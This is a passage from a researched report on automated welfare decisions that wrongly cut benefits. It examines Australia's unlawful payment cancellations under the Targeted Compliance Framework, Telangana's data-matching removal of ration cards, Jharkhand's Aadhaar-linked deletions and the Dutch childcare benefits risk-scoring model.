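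Until April 2022, the section provided that the Secretary "must" impose a penalty if a job seeker had persistently failed to meet requirements and had no reasonable excuse for the latest failure. For a third failure, the penalty was cancellation. Automating the last step made sense under that law because, once an officer had recorded that there was no excuse, only one outcome was legal and software could carry it out.

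An amendment that took effect on 8 April 2022 replaced "must" with "may". The two conditions stayed, but the officer now also had to decide whether cancellation was appropriate in the person's circumstances. According to the government's explanatory memorandum, the change allowed officials not to cancel a payment where a penalty "will have no practical effect or is otherwise not the appropriate response". It gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment and attends later the same day. Cancelling a month's income for this would be disproportionate, even if the person had no good excuse for being late.

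The software kept the old sequence. It cancelled the payment as soon as an officer recorded that there was no reasonable excuse, so the officer could not choose anything else. The Ombudsman found that the officers did not consider the further question either. The Saturday Paper, an Australian newspaper, reported that nobody had told them about the new power.

This case is awkward for laws that depend on whether a human was meaningfully involved, as Britain's now does. The officers were involved, since they investigated, spoke to the job seeker and rejected more than a quarter of the reported failures. But they were deciding whether the person had an excuse, and the software processed their answer as a decision to cancel the payment.

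The Act allows computer programs to make social security decisions and treats the results as the Secretary's own, so automation was not unlawful in itself. But this program had no way to weigh anyone's circumstances. It is unsettled whether any program could lawfully weigh them, because Australian courts have not clearly answered whether a person must exercise every discretion. The Ombudsman advises agencies to get independent legal advice before automating a discretion.

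The software made 985 of these cancellations, affecting 964 people, before DEWR paused the power on 4 July 2024. The Ombudsman concluded that the cancellations were contrary to law. This conclusion is a formal opinion, not a court judgment, but DEWR accepted all the recommendations that followed from it.

The problem may extend well beyond those 985 decisions, because the amendment also gave officers a choice over the one-week and two-week penalties. Officers upheld roughly 13,300 failures over almost the same period. If each led to a penalty, around 12,300 of those penalties took away one or two weeks' payment. The Ombudsman's finding covered only the cancellations, and DEWR kept imposing the smaller penalties until March 2025.

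### How two agencies missed it

DEWR did not expect the amendment to change anything. Officials sometimes accepted an excuse shortly after a cancellation and restored the payment, and DEWR wanted the law to support that practice more clearly. Its policy team knew the software cancelled payments automatically and assumed the legal team knew too. The legal team assumed the policy team understood the consequences of the new wording. DEWR later told the Ombudsman that the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions".

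Services Australia came close to catching the error. When it saw a draft of the bill in April 2021, it asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said a meeting was "critically important". After the meeting, DEWR wrote that the bill would not change existing processes and that it understood Services Australia had identified no impact. Services Australia raised no further concern and could not show the Ombudsman any record of its own analysis.

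The routine checks failed because neither agency had assigned anyone to compare the business rules, the written specifications for what the software should do, with the amended Act. DEWR tested its software against those rules, which had not changed, so software that followed them passed. Services Australia's quality check looked for decisions without a legal basis, but its staff believed the automatic cancellations had one.

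External lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice. It received a draft in March 2024 but kept cancelling payments until July. The Ombudsman accepted that the position in September 2023 was uncertain, but concluded that DEWR knew enough by March to stop. Because DEWR waited, job seekers bore the risk that its decisions were unlawful.

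DEWR paused the cancellations without announcing it. It told the Ombudsman about the pause in late November 2024 and mentioned it the next day in a quarterly data release. In February 2025, seven months into the pause, Services Australia was still sending letters warning people that their next failure could lead to cancellation.

### Robodebt and the missing safeguards

These events overlapped with the inquiry into Robodebt, the earlier scandal over automated welfare debts. The inquiry was a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry. In July 2023 it reported that removing human involvement from the process was a key factor in the harm Robodebt caused. Two months later DEWR learned that its own automated cancellations might be unlawful, but it continued them for almost ten more months.

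Parliament had tried to prevent something like this. The 2022 Act that changed "must" to "may" also required DEWR's Secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a legally binding set of safeguards for people using digital employment services. The framework had to cover natural justice (the right to a fair hearing and an unbiased decision), human rights, transparency, privacy and accessibility. DEWR drafted one in 2022 and 2023 but shelved it after the royal commission to wait for government-wide rules on automated decisions.

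The Ombudsman rejected this as a reason for more than three years without safeguards. DEWR could have issued the framework and revised it later. But the framework might not have prevented the unlawful cancellations, because the draft mostly put existing protections into law, and DEWR's existing checks had missed the error.

### The Deloitte review

In December 2024 DEWR commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to check whether the software matched the law and policy. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) could not confirm that it did. DEWR supplied documents listing more than 370 business rules, but they did not consistently connect the rules to any law or policy. The documents also mixed requirements that job seekers had to meet with technical patches to keep the system running. To find out why the software had penalised somebody, staff had to work backwards from the code and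 the person's records.

Deloitte also received no records of human decision-making where the law required an official to use discretion. Services Australia officers did record their findings on excuses, and the Ombudsman watched recordings of some of their interviews. The missing records probably concerned the further decision on whether to impose the penalty, which nobody was making.

The software had other faults, including one that kept people in the Penalty Zone longer than the rules allowed. DEWR's technical staff identified it in April 2020, but the department did not release a fix until 2023. The fix for this and a related fault created another fault, which wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people. In total, the known faults affected 1,326 people.

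On 24 September 2024, the Secretary paused a second cancellation power, which applies when a suspended job seeker fails to get back in touch within four weeks. Between October and December, the software cancelled the payments of 45 people under that power, even though the responsible official had decided against any cancellations.

Deloitte still argued against suspending the whole framework. It calculated a detected error rate below 0.01%, which it considered low compared with manual processing. This rate understates the problem. Deloitte compared the 1,326 people with a caseload of more than 640,000, which would give about 0.2%, so it must have counted the same job seekers again in each month or quarter to get a rate below 0.01%. Most job seekers in the caseload were never close to a financial penalty. The 1,326 people also include only those affected by the known defects, so the rate leaves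 out the 964 unlawful cancellations. Every cancellation the software made under section 42AF(2) after the amendment was unlawful.

Deloitte reissued its report in September 2025 to correct faulty references and errors in its summary of a court case. The Senate Education and Employment Legislation Committee's *Supplementary Budget Estimates 2025–26* (2025) lists the use of AI in the report among the topics that senators raised with DEWR. Deloitte maintains that the corrections did not affect its findings. The Ombudsman's separate investigation supports Deloitte's main finding that nobody could reliably trace the software's decisions back to the law.

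### Who lost payments and what they got back

First Nations people made up 46% of those whose payments the software unlawfully cancelled, compared with about 16% of people using the employment service. Almost a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or a cognitive impairment, which an official deciding whether to cancel might have considered. In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), DEWR says it now intends officials to consider the risks of homelessness and family violence.

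DEWR first wrote to the affected people in June 2025. It offered compensation only to those whose payments would have continued if an official had made the decision properly. By December it had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964, or 68%. This is the best available evidence of how often a proper decision would have kept payments going, because DEWR's reviewers apparently concluded that about two thirds of the cancellations should not have happened. They worked years later from incomplete files, so the true proportion could be higher or lower.

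Services Australia had paid 604 people a total of $872,963.80, an average of about $1,445 each, which is close to four weeks of JobSeeker Payment. Anyone who had also borrowed money or missed a bill had to make a second claim.

DEWR justified this approach by citing the government's compensation scheme for defective administration, which requires DEWR to work out what each person actually lost. The Ombudsman considered the result unfair. People had to find evidence about events up to three years old because of an error that the agencies had made and been slow to disclose. The first letter did not tell them when the unlawful cancellation had happened, and the final letter did not give the amount they would receive.

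The original cancellation letters were little better. The template that Services Australia gave the Ombudsman stated only that the person had no reasonable excuse for missing a requirement. It didn't explain why the officer had reached that view, and it put the information about reviews in small print at the end. In one of the four recorded penalty investigations that the Ombudsman's staff watched, the officer never mentioned the right to a review. A job seeker could hardly have found out from the letter alone that the law required another decision.

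### The four-week reconnection error

Many more people may have lost payments under the second power, section 42AM. After a suspension, the job seeker receives a "reconnection requirement", such as attending an appointment. If they do not meet it within four weeks of being told about it, their payment can be cancelled, which is a no-response stop as defined earlier.

The software started counting the four weeks about two days too early. It counted from the day it notified people of their original failure, but the law required counting from the day they learned of the reconnection requirement. If a job seeker heard about the failure on 1 March and about the reconnection requirement on 3 March, the legal deadline was 31 March, but the software cancelled the payment on 29 March. A job seeker who called on 30 March would have met the deadline, but the payment would already have been cancelled.

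DEWR had said publicly that unlawful cancellations under this section affected 9,510 people. Economic Justice Australia, the national body for community legal centres that specialise in social security, identified about 310,000 potentially unlawful cancellations between 2020 and 2024.

The Point's *AUKUS and AI data centres under scrutiny, estimates continues* (2026) reports that Bronwyn Field, a DEWR official, gave evidence about that estimate to a Senate hearing. She said the department's work had produced a number "in the vicinity of that", and added that between 55% and 70% of these people may have lost eligibility anyway because they had found work and earned too much. That range came from a survey of participants conducted for another purpose.

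If 70% of the 310,000 had moved into work, the remainder would be 93,000, which The Point presents as the most conservative reading of the evidence. If 55% had, the remainder would be about 139,500.

DEWR has not published a count of people who were still eligible, and neither number is such a count. Some of those without a job may have lost eligibility for another reason, such as a partner's income or a move to a different benefit. The survey may not represent people who stopped responding to their provider. Reports also mix counts of cancellations with counts of people, and one person can have several cancellations. Tens of thousands of people plausibly lost a payment they were still entitled to, but the evidence doesn't support a more exact estimate.

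Field's qualification still matters. Someone who starts a full-time job and ignores messages from an employment service loses nothing when the benefit ends, even if the software ended it two days too soon. That cancellation may be as legally defective as one that left a sick person without rent money. The 310,000 figure is therefore a much better measure of possible breaches of the law than of harm.

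### What resumed in October 2026

Michael West Media's *System that cancelled welfare payments taken offline* (June 2026) reported that the software would be offline for several months. On 4 August, DEWR announced plans to bring back two of the paused powers, and both resumed on 26 October. DEWR can again cancel payments when people miss the four-week reconnection deadline, and suspend payments when people refuse a suitable job or fail to start one.

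Before the restart, DEWR erased every recorded failure and lifted all active suspensions. It reports that the software now uses the correct dates and that notices explain why a reconnection requirement exists, how to meet it and how to ask for a review. A job seeker who misses a requirement has five business days to respond before suspension, and then four weeks before cancellation. DEWR says the five days apply to anyone who commits a failure. If that includes people in the Penalty Zone, DEWR has adopted the Ombudsman's recommendation.

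The other powers remain paused. DEWR's current Secretary, Simon Duggan, expected them to resume in the first quarter of 2027, once DEWR had put in place "enhanced human decision making" (Duggan, 2026, *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*).

| Power | Section of the Act | Position after 26 October 2026 | Covered by "enhanced human decision making" |
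|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel for missing the reconnection deadline | 42AM | Resumed | Not in the August plan |
| Suspend for refusing suitable work | 42AG(1)(a) | Resumed | Not in the August plan |
| Cancel for persistent failures | 42AF(2) | Paused | Yes |
| Reduce for persistent failures | 42AF(2) | Paused | Yes |
| Cancel for refusing suitable work | 42AG(1)(b) | Paused | Yes |
| Cancel or withhold payment after a person leaves or loses a job through their own conduct | 42AH | Paused | Yes |

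It is unclear whether an official decides each of the resumed cancellations. DEWR describes corrected dates, clearer notices and better training in its account of the changes, but does not say who or what makes the final decision under section 42AM. For suspensions over refused work, however, it says that a provider must first declare itself satisfied that the failure occurred. This difference, together with the August plan, suggests that software may still complete the reconnection cancellations on its own. DEWR has not confirmed this, and the new training could mean that staff have some part in them.

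In December 2025 DEWR promised that officials would consider a job seeker's circumstances before any decision to reduce or cancel a payment "for mutual obligation failures", the official term for missed requirements. A reconnection cancellation normally begins with one of those failures, so if no official decides on the cancellation, DEWR has narrowed its commitment. However, DEWR also said it would remove automated decisions "where required by law", and it may have concluded that section 42AM does not require a human decision.

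Welfare groups urged the government to abandon the restart of penalties. The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reports their concern that unresolved legal questions and weak safeguards could leave people without money for food or rent. They had earlier objected that the planned reforms did not cover enough of the process. Jeremy Poxon of the Antipoverty Centre, a campaign group, told The Point that the government's response would not stop unlawful suspensions. Providers still decide whether to record a failure and suspend a payment.

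DEWR's first argument for resuming the penalties is legal. Parliament has kept them in the Act, and Duggan argues that the department is responsible for operating the system as Parliament enacted it. A department that permanently declined to apply penalties it disliked would also be ignoring the law. DEWR has paused powers when it found problems, paid for outside reviews and published their criticisms. It has kept the most severe penalties on hold until officials can make the decisions properly. If its survey figures are roughly right, most reconnection cancellations affect people who have found work.

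Duggan said in August that DEWR and Services Australia were still identifying people who might have lost out because of earlier cancellations, and would gradually invite compensation claims. He also expected a draft Digital Protections Framework to go out for four weeks of public consultation that month, more than four years after Parliament required the framework.

DEWR may have promised human decisions for some powers and not others because of the number of cases. The 985 cancellations for persistent failures amounted to eight or nine a week nationwide, and an officer was already speaking to the people concerned, so asking one more question would have added little work. If Economic Justice Australia's total is about right, reconnection cancellations ran at well over 1,000 a week, and these people had by definition not been in touch.

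When DEWR assesses compensation, it plans to check whether the person had found a job, earned too much for the benefit or moved to another payment. It could check the same records before cancelling a payment. On the department's figures, these checks would account for more than half of the cases, and officials could spend their time trying to reach the people who still appeared to have no other income.

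## Ration cards cancelled by data matching in Telangana

Telangana, a state of more than 30 million people in southern India, cancelled over 1.86 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019 without notifying the families who held them. A ration card lets a poor household buy grain far below the market price, so these families lost food rather than cash. The software sometimes matched a person to someone else's records, and it listed a rickshaw puller as a car owner. In Australia, the agencies misapplied the law, but it was clear whose payment the software was cancelling.

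The main account is the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), an investigation by Al Jazeera and the Reporters' Collective, a group of Indian journalists.

### One profile from thirty databases

The system, Samagra Vedika, draws on as many as 30 government databases and combines their records into a profile of each person and family. The records cover vehicles, houses, land, pensions, and electricity and water connections. A private company, Posidex Technologies, developed the system. Police in Hyderabad, the state capital, first used it in 2016 to build profiles of people of interest. The state tried it on food cards the same year and by 2018 had extended it to most of its welfare schemes.

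To qualify for a food card, a family must earn less than 150,000 rupees (about $1,800) a year in the countryside or 200,000 in a city. It must not own a four-wheeled vehicle or a business such as a shop, and no member may have a regular job. Samagra Vedika searches the databases for anything that breaks these conditions and marks the family ineligible if it finds a close enough match. The conditions are fixed rules that a clerk could apply, but the software first uses machine learning to decide which records belong to the family.

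Officials used to check applicants through home visits and paper documents. After 2016, they still had to verify applicants, but they also had to consult the Samagra Vedika software before deciding. They had to give reasons and evidence to disagree with the software but apparently not to agree with it, so when it flagged a family, refusing them was easier than approving them.

### How two records become one person

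Entity resolution means deciding whether two records refer to the same person. Amnesty International (2024) explained the technique in a technical study of Samagra Vedika. Different departments might record one man as "N Radha Murali Krishna" and "N Radha Muralee Krishna". Like other fuzzy matching, entity resolution tolerates such differences by scoring how alike the records are.

The software first cleans the data and sorts records into groups of plausible matches, a step called blocking. Telangana had more than 380 million records. Comparing every pair would take n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or about 72 quadrillion. If blocking sorted the records into groups of 1,000, the total would fall to about 190 billion. However, the software would not compare two records of the same person if they were in different groups.

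Next, the software compares the records within each group, field by field. Samagra Vedika appears to use the name and address and, where a database holds them, the date of birth, telephone number and father's name. Suppose K. Ramesh, who sells vegetables from a handcart, has a food card, and K. Ramesh Kumar, five doors away, owns a car. The names, similarities and weights in this example are invented, and Posidex's model may combine the fields in a more complicated way.

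| Field and weight | Food card | Vehicle register | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, 0.4 | K. Ramesh | K. Ramesh Kumar | 0.80 |
| Father's name, 0.2 | K. Yellaiah | K. Ellaiah | 0.90 |
| Address, 0.3 | 14-3 Nehru Nagar | 14-8 Nehru Nagar | 0.95 |
| Date of birth, 0.1 | 1971 | missing | 0.50 |

The score is the weighted sum:

(0.4 × 0.80) + (0.2 × 0.90) + (0.3 × 0.95) + (0.1 × 0.50) = 0.835

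If the threshold for a match is 0.80, the software treats the two men as the same person. It then groups all the records linked to that person, a step called clustering, and adds the car to Ramesh's profile. His whole family becomes ineligible under the rule against four-wheeled vehicles. The car will also appear in the profile when it is used for any other welfare scheme.

Raising the threshold to 0.85 would keep Ramesh from being flagged, but it would also miss some real car owners. For example, B. Srinivas might have registered his car as "Srinivas Bandi" before he moved to another street, so that his two records score only 0.77. Any threshold low enough to flag Srinivas would also flag Ramesh. Only more information, such as the missing date of birth or the vehicle's registration papers, can distinguish the two cases.

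Amnesty International argues that governments have an incentive to set the threshold low, because they pay for these systems and need to show savings. As evidence, it cites a presentation to the World Bank in which Telangana put savings first and mentioned false accusations of fraud only much later. The presentation gives the argument some support, but it doesn't show where Telangana set the threshold. The state maintains that the system "never misses the right match" and produces the fewest possible false ones, but no threshold can guarantee both, as the example of Ramesh and Srinivas shows.

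Outsiders have been unable to test the claim. The state refused to give the journalists the source code or even the data formats, saying the company had rights over them. Amnesty International then spent a year planning an audit of EntityMatch, the general-purpose Posidex product that Samagra Vedika is based on. Amnesty intended to submit made-up records and see which ones the software linked, but access cost too much.

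### Bismillah Bee's card

Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow in Hyderabad, peels garlic for a living and shares a three-room house with 12 relatives. Her family's old ration card classed the family as below the poverty line. She and her husband, Syed Ali, could buy up to 12 kilograms of rice for 12 rupees, when the same amount would have cost about 480 rupees at the market.

The state cancelled the card in 2016. Officials held her application for a new one for four years and rejected it in 2021 because the family supposedly owned a car. Samagra Vedika had wrongly matched her husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. Her husband was dying of mouth cancer during the pandemic while she went from office to office trying to prove that they were poor.

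A local charity, the Association for Socio-Economic Empowerment of the Marginalised, helped her find the car's registration number and trace its real owner. Officials accepted that the software had made a mistake. They still refused the card, claiming that the family earned too much, which the journalists found to be untrue. Nobody from the government had visited the house. In January 2024, more than seven years after the cancellation, she was still waiting.

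The charity showed that the match was false using only a vehicle registration number, which the state's vehicle database must already have held. An official could have looked up the owner in 2021 before rejecting the application.

The documented mistake explains the refusal in 2021, but the journalists do not give the reason for the original cancellation in 2016. The statewide total of 1.86 million cancellations starts in 2014, two years before Samagra Vedika existed, and includes some cards that ended for ordinary reasons. According to The News Minute's *Telangana govt to issue new ration cards to all eligible families*, the authorities revoked 246,000 cards after Telangana separated from Andhra Pradesh and people moved back there. An unknown share of the 1.86 million cancellations came from false matches. The investigation attributes "several thousand" wrongful exclusions to faulty data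 and bad decisions by the software.

No one whose card was cancelled received notice, whatever the reason for the cancellation. The Caravan, an Indian magazine, described a family of six who tried repeatedly to collect their rations in 2019. Their fingerprints would not register on the shop's machine, and eventually the dealer told them their card no longer existed. During the lockdown that followed, they lived on food distributed in their area. The state also rejected 142,086 new applications without notice over the same years.

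### The Supreme Court order of 2022

S. Q. Masood, an activist who works with the charity that helped Bee, challenged the cancellations in court on behalf of the excluded families. Telangana's High Court dismissed his petition in March 2021 because the state had lifted its lockdown. He appealed to India's Supreme Court, which criticised the dismissal as "cryptic" and took up the case on 27 April 2022.

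In *S Q Masood versus State of Telangana* (2022), the Supreme Court of India directed the state to verify in the field every ration card it had cancelled under the central government's 2016 instructions. The state also had to consider cardholders' complaints "without undue delay". The chief secretary, Telangana's most senior civil servant, had to explain in a sworn statement what field checks, if any, officials had made before the cancellations. The order puts the number of cancelled cards at 1.9 million. The Deccan Herald reported 2.1 million and said the software had used 17 parameters.

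The judges were blunter in the courtroom. Chowdhury (2022), in *'You Cannot Cancel Before Verification'*, reports that they reminded the state that it was dealing with people who depended on rations, and that this was "not a luxury litigation". Masood's lawyer had argued that cancelling cards by algorithm violated the Supreme Court's earlier Puttaswamy judgment on the right to privacy. According to the Lokmat Times, the judges responded that the state should have been more cautious.

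The written order, barely two pages long, is much narrower than those remarks. It does not rule on whether the software or the cancellations were lawful. The judges also did not restore anyone's rations during the checks or set a deadline for them, so a family with a wrongly cancelled card still had to wait for an official to act.

### What the recheck missed

The latest public figures run to July 2022, three months after the order.

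| Stage of the recheck | Number | Share of the 1.9 million cancelled cards |
|---|---|---|
| Applications for verification | 491,899 | 26% |
| Applications processed | 205,734 | 11% |
| Applications approved | 15,471 | 0.8% |

The state approved 7.5% of the applications it processed. The journalists concluded that it had wrongly cancelled at least 7.5% of the cards, and contrasted this with the government's earlier claim that the system attached a vehicle or house to the wrong person in fewer than 5% of cases. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the recheck covered cancellations for any reason. But even a 5% error rate, if it applied to the 1.86 million cancelled cards, would affect 93,000 families.

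The recheck probably missed many wrongful cancellations. The court had ordered the state to verify every card, but the published figures are for applications, which suggests that families had to apply. About three quarters did not, some presumably because they had died or left the state in the six years since 2016. Others may never have learned why their rations ended or that they could apply again.

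A check in 2022 also tests whether a family qualifies in 2022, not whether it qualified when its card was cancelled. If a son found a regular job in 2021, the family would fail, even though the state had wrongly denied it food for the previous five years. Families that still qualified needed papers to prove it and an official willing to accept them. Bee proved that she had no car but was still refused because of her income, so a recheck run in the same way would have counted her cancellation as correct.

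The 7.5% could also overstate the share of cards wrongly cancelled. A family that was comfortable in 2016 and poor by 2022 might pass. The people who applied were also probably more likely to qualify than those who did not, since nobody applies on behalf of a duplicate card or a dead cardholder. Extending the 7.5% to all 1.9 million cards would give about 143,000 wrongful cancellations, but there is no good reason to expect the same rate among families that never applied. A reliable estimate would need a random sample of cancelled cards and a visit to each address soon after the cancellation.

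### Deleted cards in Jharkhand

The economists Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) did a similar study in Jharkhand, a poorer state in eastern India. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* examines what happened when the state tied its rations to Aadhaar, India's national identity number, which is linked to fingerprints and iris scans. The system checked identity and did not try to predict who owned a car. The government cancelled cards that families had not linked to an Aadhaar number.

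The study covered 132 blocks, or subdistricts, in ten randomly chosen districts. In 87 of them, cardholders had to confirm their identity on a fingerprint machine before buying grain. The other blocks served as a comparison group until May 2017, when they got the machines too. The researchers surveyed households to measure leakage, the gap between the grain the government sends to ration shops and the grain cardholders receive.

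Fingerprint checks alone did not reduce leakage, but they excluded some legitimate cardholders and forced others to make extra trips, some of which cost a day's wages. Jean Drèze, an economist who has long studied Indian food rations, and his colleagues had reached the same conclusion, which they called "pain without gain", in a smaller survey.

In July 2017 the government began using the machines' records to adjust deliveries, a policy called reconciliation. If a shop's records showed unsold grain, the government sent that much less the next month. According to the records, the average shop in the 87 blocks held 7.7 tonnes, about a month's supply, but many dealers had already disposed of theirs. Deliveries in those blocks fell by about 38%. Smaller rations for cardholders accounted for 49% of the reduction, and lower leakage accounted for the rest. In the first month, an extra 1.6 million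 people received nothing. After many complaints from dealers and families, the government dropped the policy within four months, but brought it back in August 2018.

The two groups of economists disagree about what this shows. Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that corruption fell, but that the policy substantially harmed the 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries who lost access at some point. They think it could have worked without this harm if dealers had not been held responsible for grain that was already missing. Drèze and his co-authors reply, on the policy site Ideas for India, that the government only recovered previously missing grain for a few weeks, partly at the expense of the poor. They also point out that the randomised part of the study found no fall in leakage. The evidence on reconciliation comes from comparing the same places before and after the policy began, so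 it is weaker than the subtitle "Experimental Evidence from India" suggests.

The cancelled cards are much less disputed. Jharkhand cancelled about 6% of the ration cards in the study districts between 2016 and 2018 and announced that it had removed fakes. The researchers' sample of 3,901 cards included 213 that the state had cancelled. According to The Wire, an Indian news site, 26 of these were fake. The other 187, or 88%, belonged to real households. Sampling error could move that figure by four or five percentage points either way, which is too little to support the government's claim.

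The Wire adds that these households were "qualified" for rations, but the evidence doesn't establish that, since a family can be real and still earn too much to qualify. Drèze and his co-authors expect such cases to be a small minority, because most households in rural Jharkhand are eligible and the cancellations had little to do with eligibility. The families that had not linked their cards tended to be poorer, less educated and from lower castes. The state didn't tell them that it had cancelled their cards, or why. Its announcements in 2017 gave inconsistent totals, ranging from 300,000 cancelled cards to 1.16 million.

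Jharkhand's 88% and Telangana's 7.5% are compatible because they measure different things. The researchers in Jharkhand checked whether a household existed, while officials in Telangana checked whether it currently met every condition, and only if it had applied. The two states also cancelled cards for different reasons, so the Jharkhand figure cannot be used to estimate what Telangana's leaves out. It does show that a government's description of cancelled cards as fake can be very unreliable until somebody visits the addresses.

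### The case for removing cards

Theft from the ration system is a serious problem. Estimates for Jharkhand between 2001 and 2008 put leakage at 80% to 85% of the grain. Duplicate cards and cards in the names of dead people let dealers claim food that no family receives. India has also relied heavily on local officials, who could demand bribes or favour their friends.

Jayesh Ranjan, the senior civil servant in Telangana's information technology department, defended Samagra Vedika to the journalists by describing the old in-person checks as opaque, dependent on officials' discretion and prone to corruption. He said the state had bought the software through an open tender, and that departments had tested it on samples in several places and found "very high levels of accuracy". India's finance ministry praised the system in its 2019 Economic Survey. Posidex advertises savings of a few hundred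 crore rupees (several billion rupees) a year for a state government.

Neither Telangana nor Posidex has published data that would let anyone check these claims. Savings figures would not be enough to verify them because, like the British estimates, they would include money that entitled families lost.

The gain from deleting ration cards depends on how many are fake or duplicate. In the comparison areas of the Jharkhand study, at most 3% of cards were fake in early 2017, and leakage had already fallen to about 20%. Drèze and his co-authors credit earlier reforms, such as computerised records, a public website and campaigns that taught families how much grain they were owed. Much of the remaining theft was by dealers who handed over less than the full ration. A dealer can give a family 15 kilograms and record 20 even when the family's card is genuine. Telangana may have had more duplicates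 than Jharkhand, which would strengthen its case for deleting cards, but officials can remove a duplicate just as easily if they visit the household first.

### Haryana and the national deletions

Other states have built systems on the same model. Amnesty International names Haryana's family identity database, Parivar Pehchan Patra, and versions in Tamil Nadu, Karnataka, and Jammu and Kashmir. Such systems can compare pension lists with death registers to find payments that continue after a pensioner has died. If a system wrongly matches a living pensioner with a dead person who has a similar name, it records the pensioner as dead. The Reporters' Collective has reported on a government that declared a living man dead and stopped his pension. This should be the easiest error in this section to prevent, because an official can check by visiting the pensioner at home.

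State governments across India have continued to delete ration cards, removing 24.9 million between 2020 and 2025, with about 203 million still in circulation, according to Outlook India's *Government Deleted 2.49 Crore Ration Cards In Five Years* (2025). The central government's stated reasons include duplicates, ineligibility, deaths, permanent moves and mismatches in electronic identity checks. It told Parliament that it had received no complaints of wrongful deletion.

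That is weak evidence that the deletions were correct. The Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food and Public Distribution has told Parliament that the states are responsible for deciding which cards to remove, so a family would naturally complain to its state. The ministry also has no data on how many cards the states cancelled because of electronic identity checks. It has advised the states to verify cases properly, including through field visits.

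The central government now sends flags to the states through a "Rightful Targeting" dashboard. According to a reply in the Parliament of India (2025), Punjab deleted flagged beneficiaries after field verification, which is the order the Supreme Court judges had demanded from Telangana. But the central government also pressed Punjab to act immediately on its large number of flags and to speed up identity checks, which about 2.07 million of its 15.2 million beneficiaries had not completed. If Punjab removes people just for missing that check, those will be no-response stops, and hurried field visits may not catch them.

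Two of the women who had gone to the Telangana High Court won a ruling in November 2023 that they were eligible, but had to wait for their cards until the state next issued them. One was Maher Bee, whom the software had also recorded as a car owner, although polio had left her husband unable to drive. When a new government invited applications in January 2024, it was still using Samagra Vedika, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024). By December 2024, about 1.8 million applications were pending.

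The state finally began issuing cards in 2025. The Deccan Chronicle reports that officials were checking applications ward by ward and that the civil supplies department had ordered detailed field surveys. In one early batch, Hanamkonda district had issued 323 cards from 32,987 applications, with the rest under review. Telangana later began distributing more than 560,000 cards, and South First quotes its civil supplies minister promising "no bribes, no brokers, no waiting lists". Many of those cards will have gone to families that had never had one, so it is unclear from the total how many of the cancelled households are receiving rations again.

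## Dutch childcare benefits and European law on automated decisions

The Dutch state pays working parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. Between 2005 and 2019, the tax administration wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud and demanded that they repay the allowance in full, which for many meant tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

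From 2013 the Dutch tax administration used a machine-learning model to pick out risky claims, and the model discriminated against foreigners. The model produced only a risk score. Officials reviewed the claims it selected and decided whether to stop the payment, though many accounts blame the algorithm. Human review before payments stopped, which the families in Telangana lacked, did not protect the Dutch families.

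### How the model scored a claim

The Dutch benefits system relies on trust. Parents apply for the benefit before buying childcare, the benefits service pays an advance within eight weeks, and it settles the final amount after the year ends. A mistake can therefore continue for months and become a large debt. Staff built the model to catch mistakes early. They were also under political pressure, because news broke in 2013 that a gang had been bringing Bulgarians to the Netherlands to register at an address, claim benefits and leave.

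The Dutch finance ministry's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), explains how the model worked. Staff gave it thousands of claims that officials had checked by hand and found correct or incorrect. The software looked for characteristics more common in one group than the other, and gave the most weight to those that separated the groups best. For example, if errors were more frequent among families living over ten kilometres from their childcare, a longer distance raised the score.

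The childcare version used several dozen indicators, including the type of care, the parents' income, their existing benefit debts, whether they had a partner, and the number and ages of their children. One of the stronger indicators was how much of the bill the parents paid themselves, because officials had found more errors among those who paid little. However, the state covers up to 96% of the cost for the poorest families, so a small contribution also indicates a low income.

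Another indicator recorded whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. People with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch, and the model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities. On a scorecard from May 2018, Dutch applicants apparently received 8 points and others −1. The ministry confirms that lacking Dutch nationality raised the risk, so more points must have meant less risk. Staff included the indicator partly because of the Bulgarian fraud and partly because they found that foreign applicants had more trouble with the forms. The second reason is a poor argument for delaying payments to applicants who needed help with the forms.

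Staff removed the nationality indicator from the childcare model in October 2018, when it no longer helped to predict errors, and from the housing benefit model after April 2019. A second indicator measured how long ago the applicant had received a Dutch citizen service number. According to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), a letter to parliament, the model's documentation described the purpose of this second indicator as finding out how long somebody had been in the country.

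Each month the model gave every new or changed claim a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority, found that the 100 highest-scoring claims went to officials for review. That cannot have been the usual number, because the model selected 26,054 childcare claims between April 2013 and November 2019, or about 326 a month. The ministry explains that the number varied with how many staff were free, so the same score could lead to a review in one month and not in another.

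Staff also trained the model on the results of reviews it had triggered. If an official marked a claim incorrect because a parent had not sent a document, the claim could become a training example, and the model would learn to flag similar parents. Existing debts could have a similar effect, since a family that had to repay money after one review would look riskier at the next. The training data also included some randomly selected claims, which would have limited this problem but not removed it.

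### What officials knew

The officials who reviewed the selected claims did not know a claim's score or why it had been selected. They checked each claim against the legal conditions and asked the parents for evidence if something seemed wrong.

Hiding the score keeps officials from deferring to it, as people in experiments often do, but it also means they don't know what to look for and cannot tell the parents what raised the suspicion. The British families could at least see that HMRC believed they had gone abroad, whereas a Dutch parent might get a clear list of documents to send without learning why the service had chosen that claim from hundreds of thousands.

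### From selection to a stop

If a new claim was selected for review, the family received no payment until an official had finished the review, which took one month or, in some cases, several. The ministry accepts that this delay could cause financial difficulties. If a family already receiving the allowance reported a change, the old amount continued during the review, but any increase had to wait.

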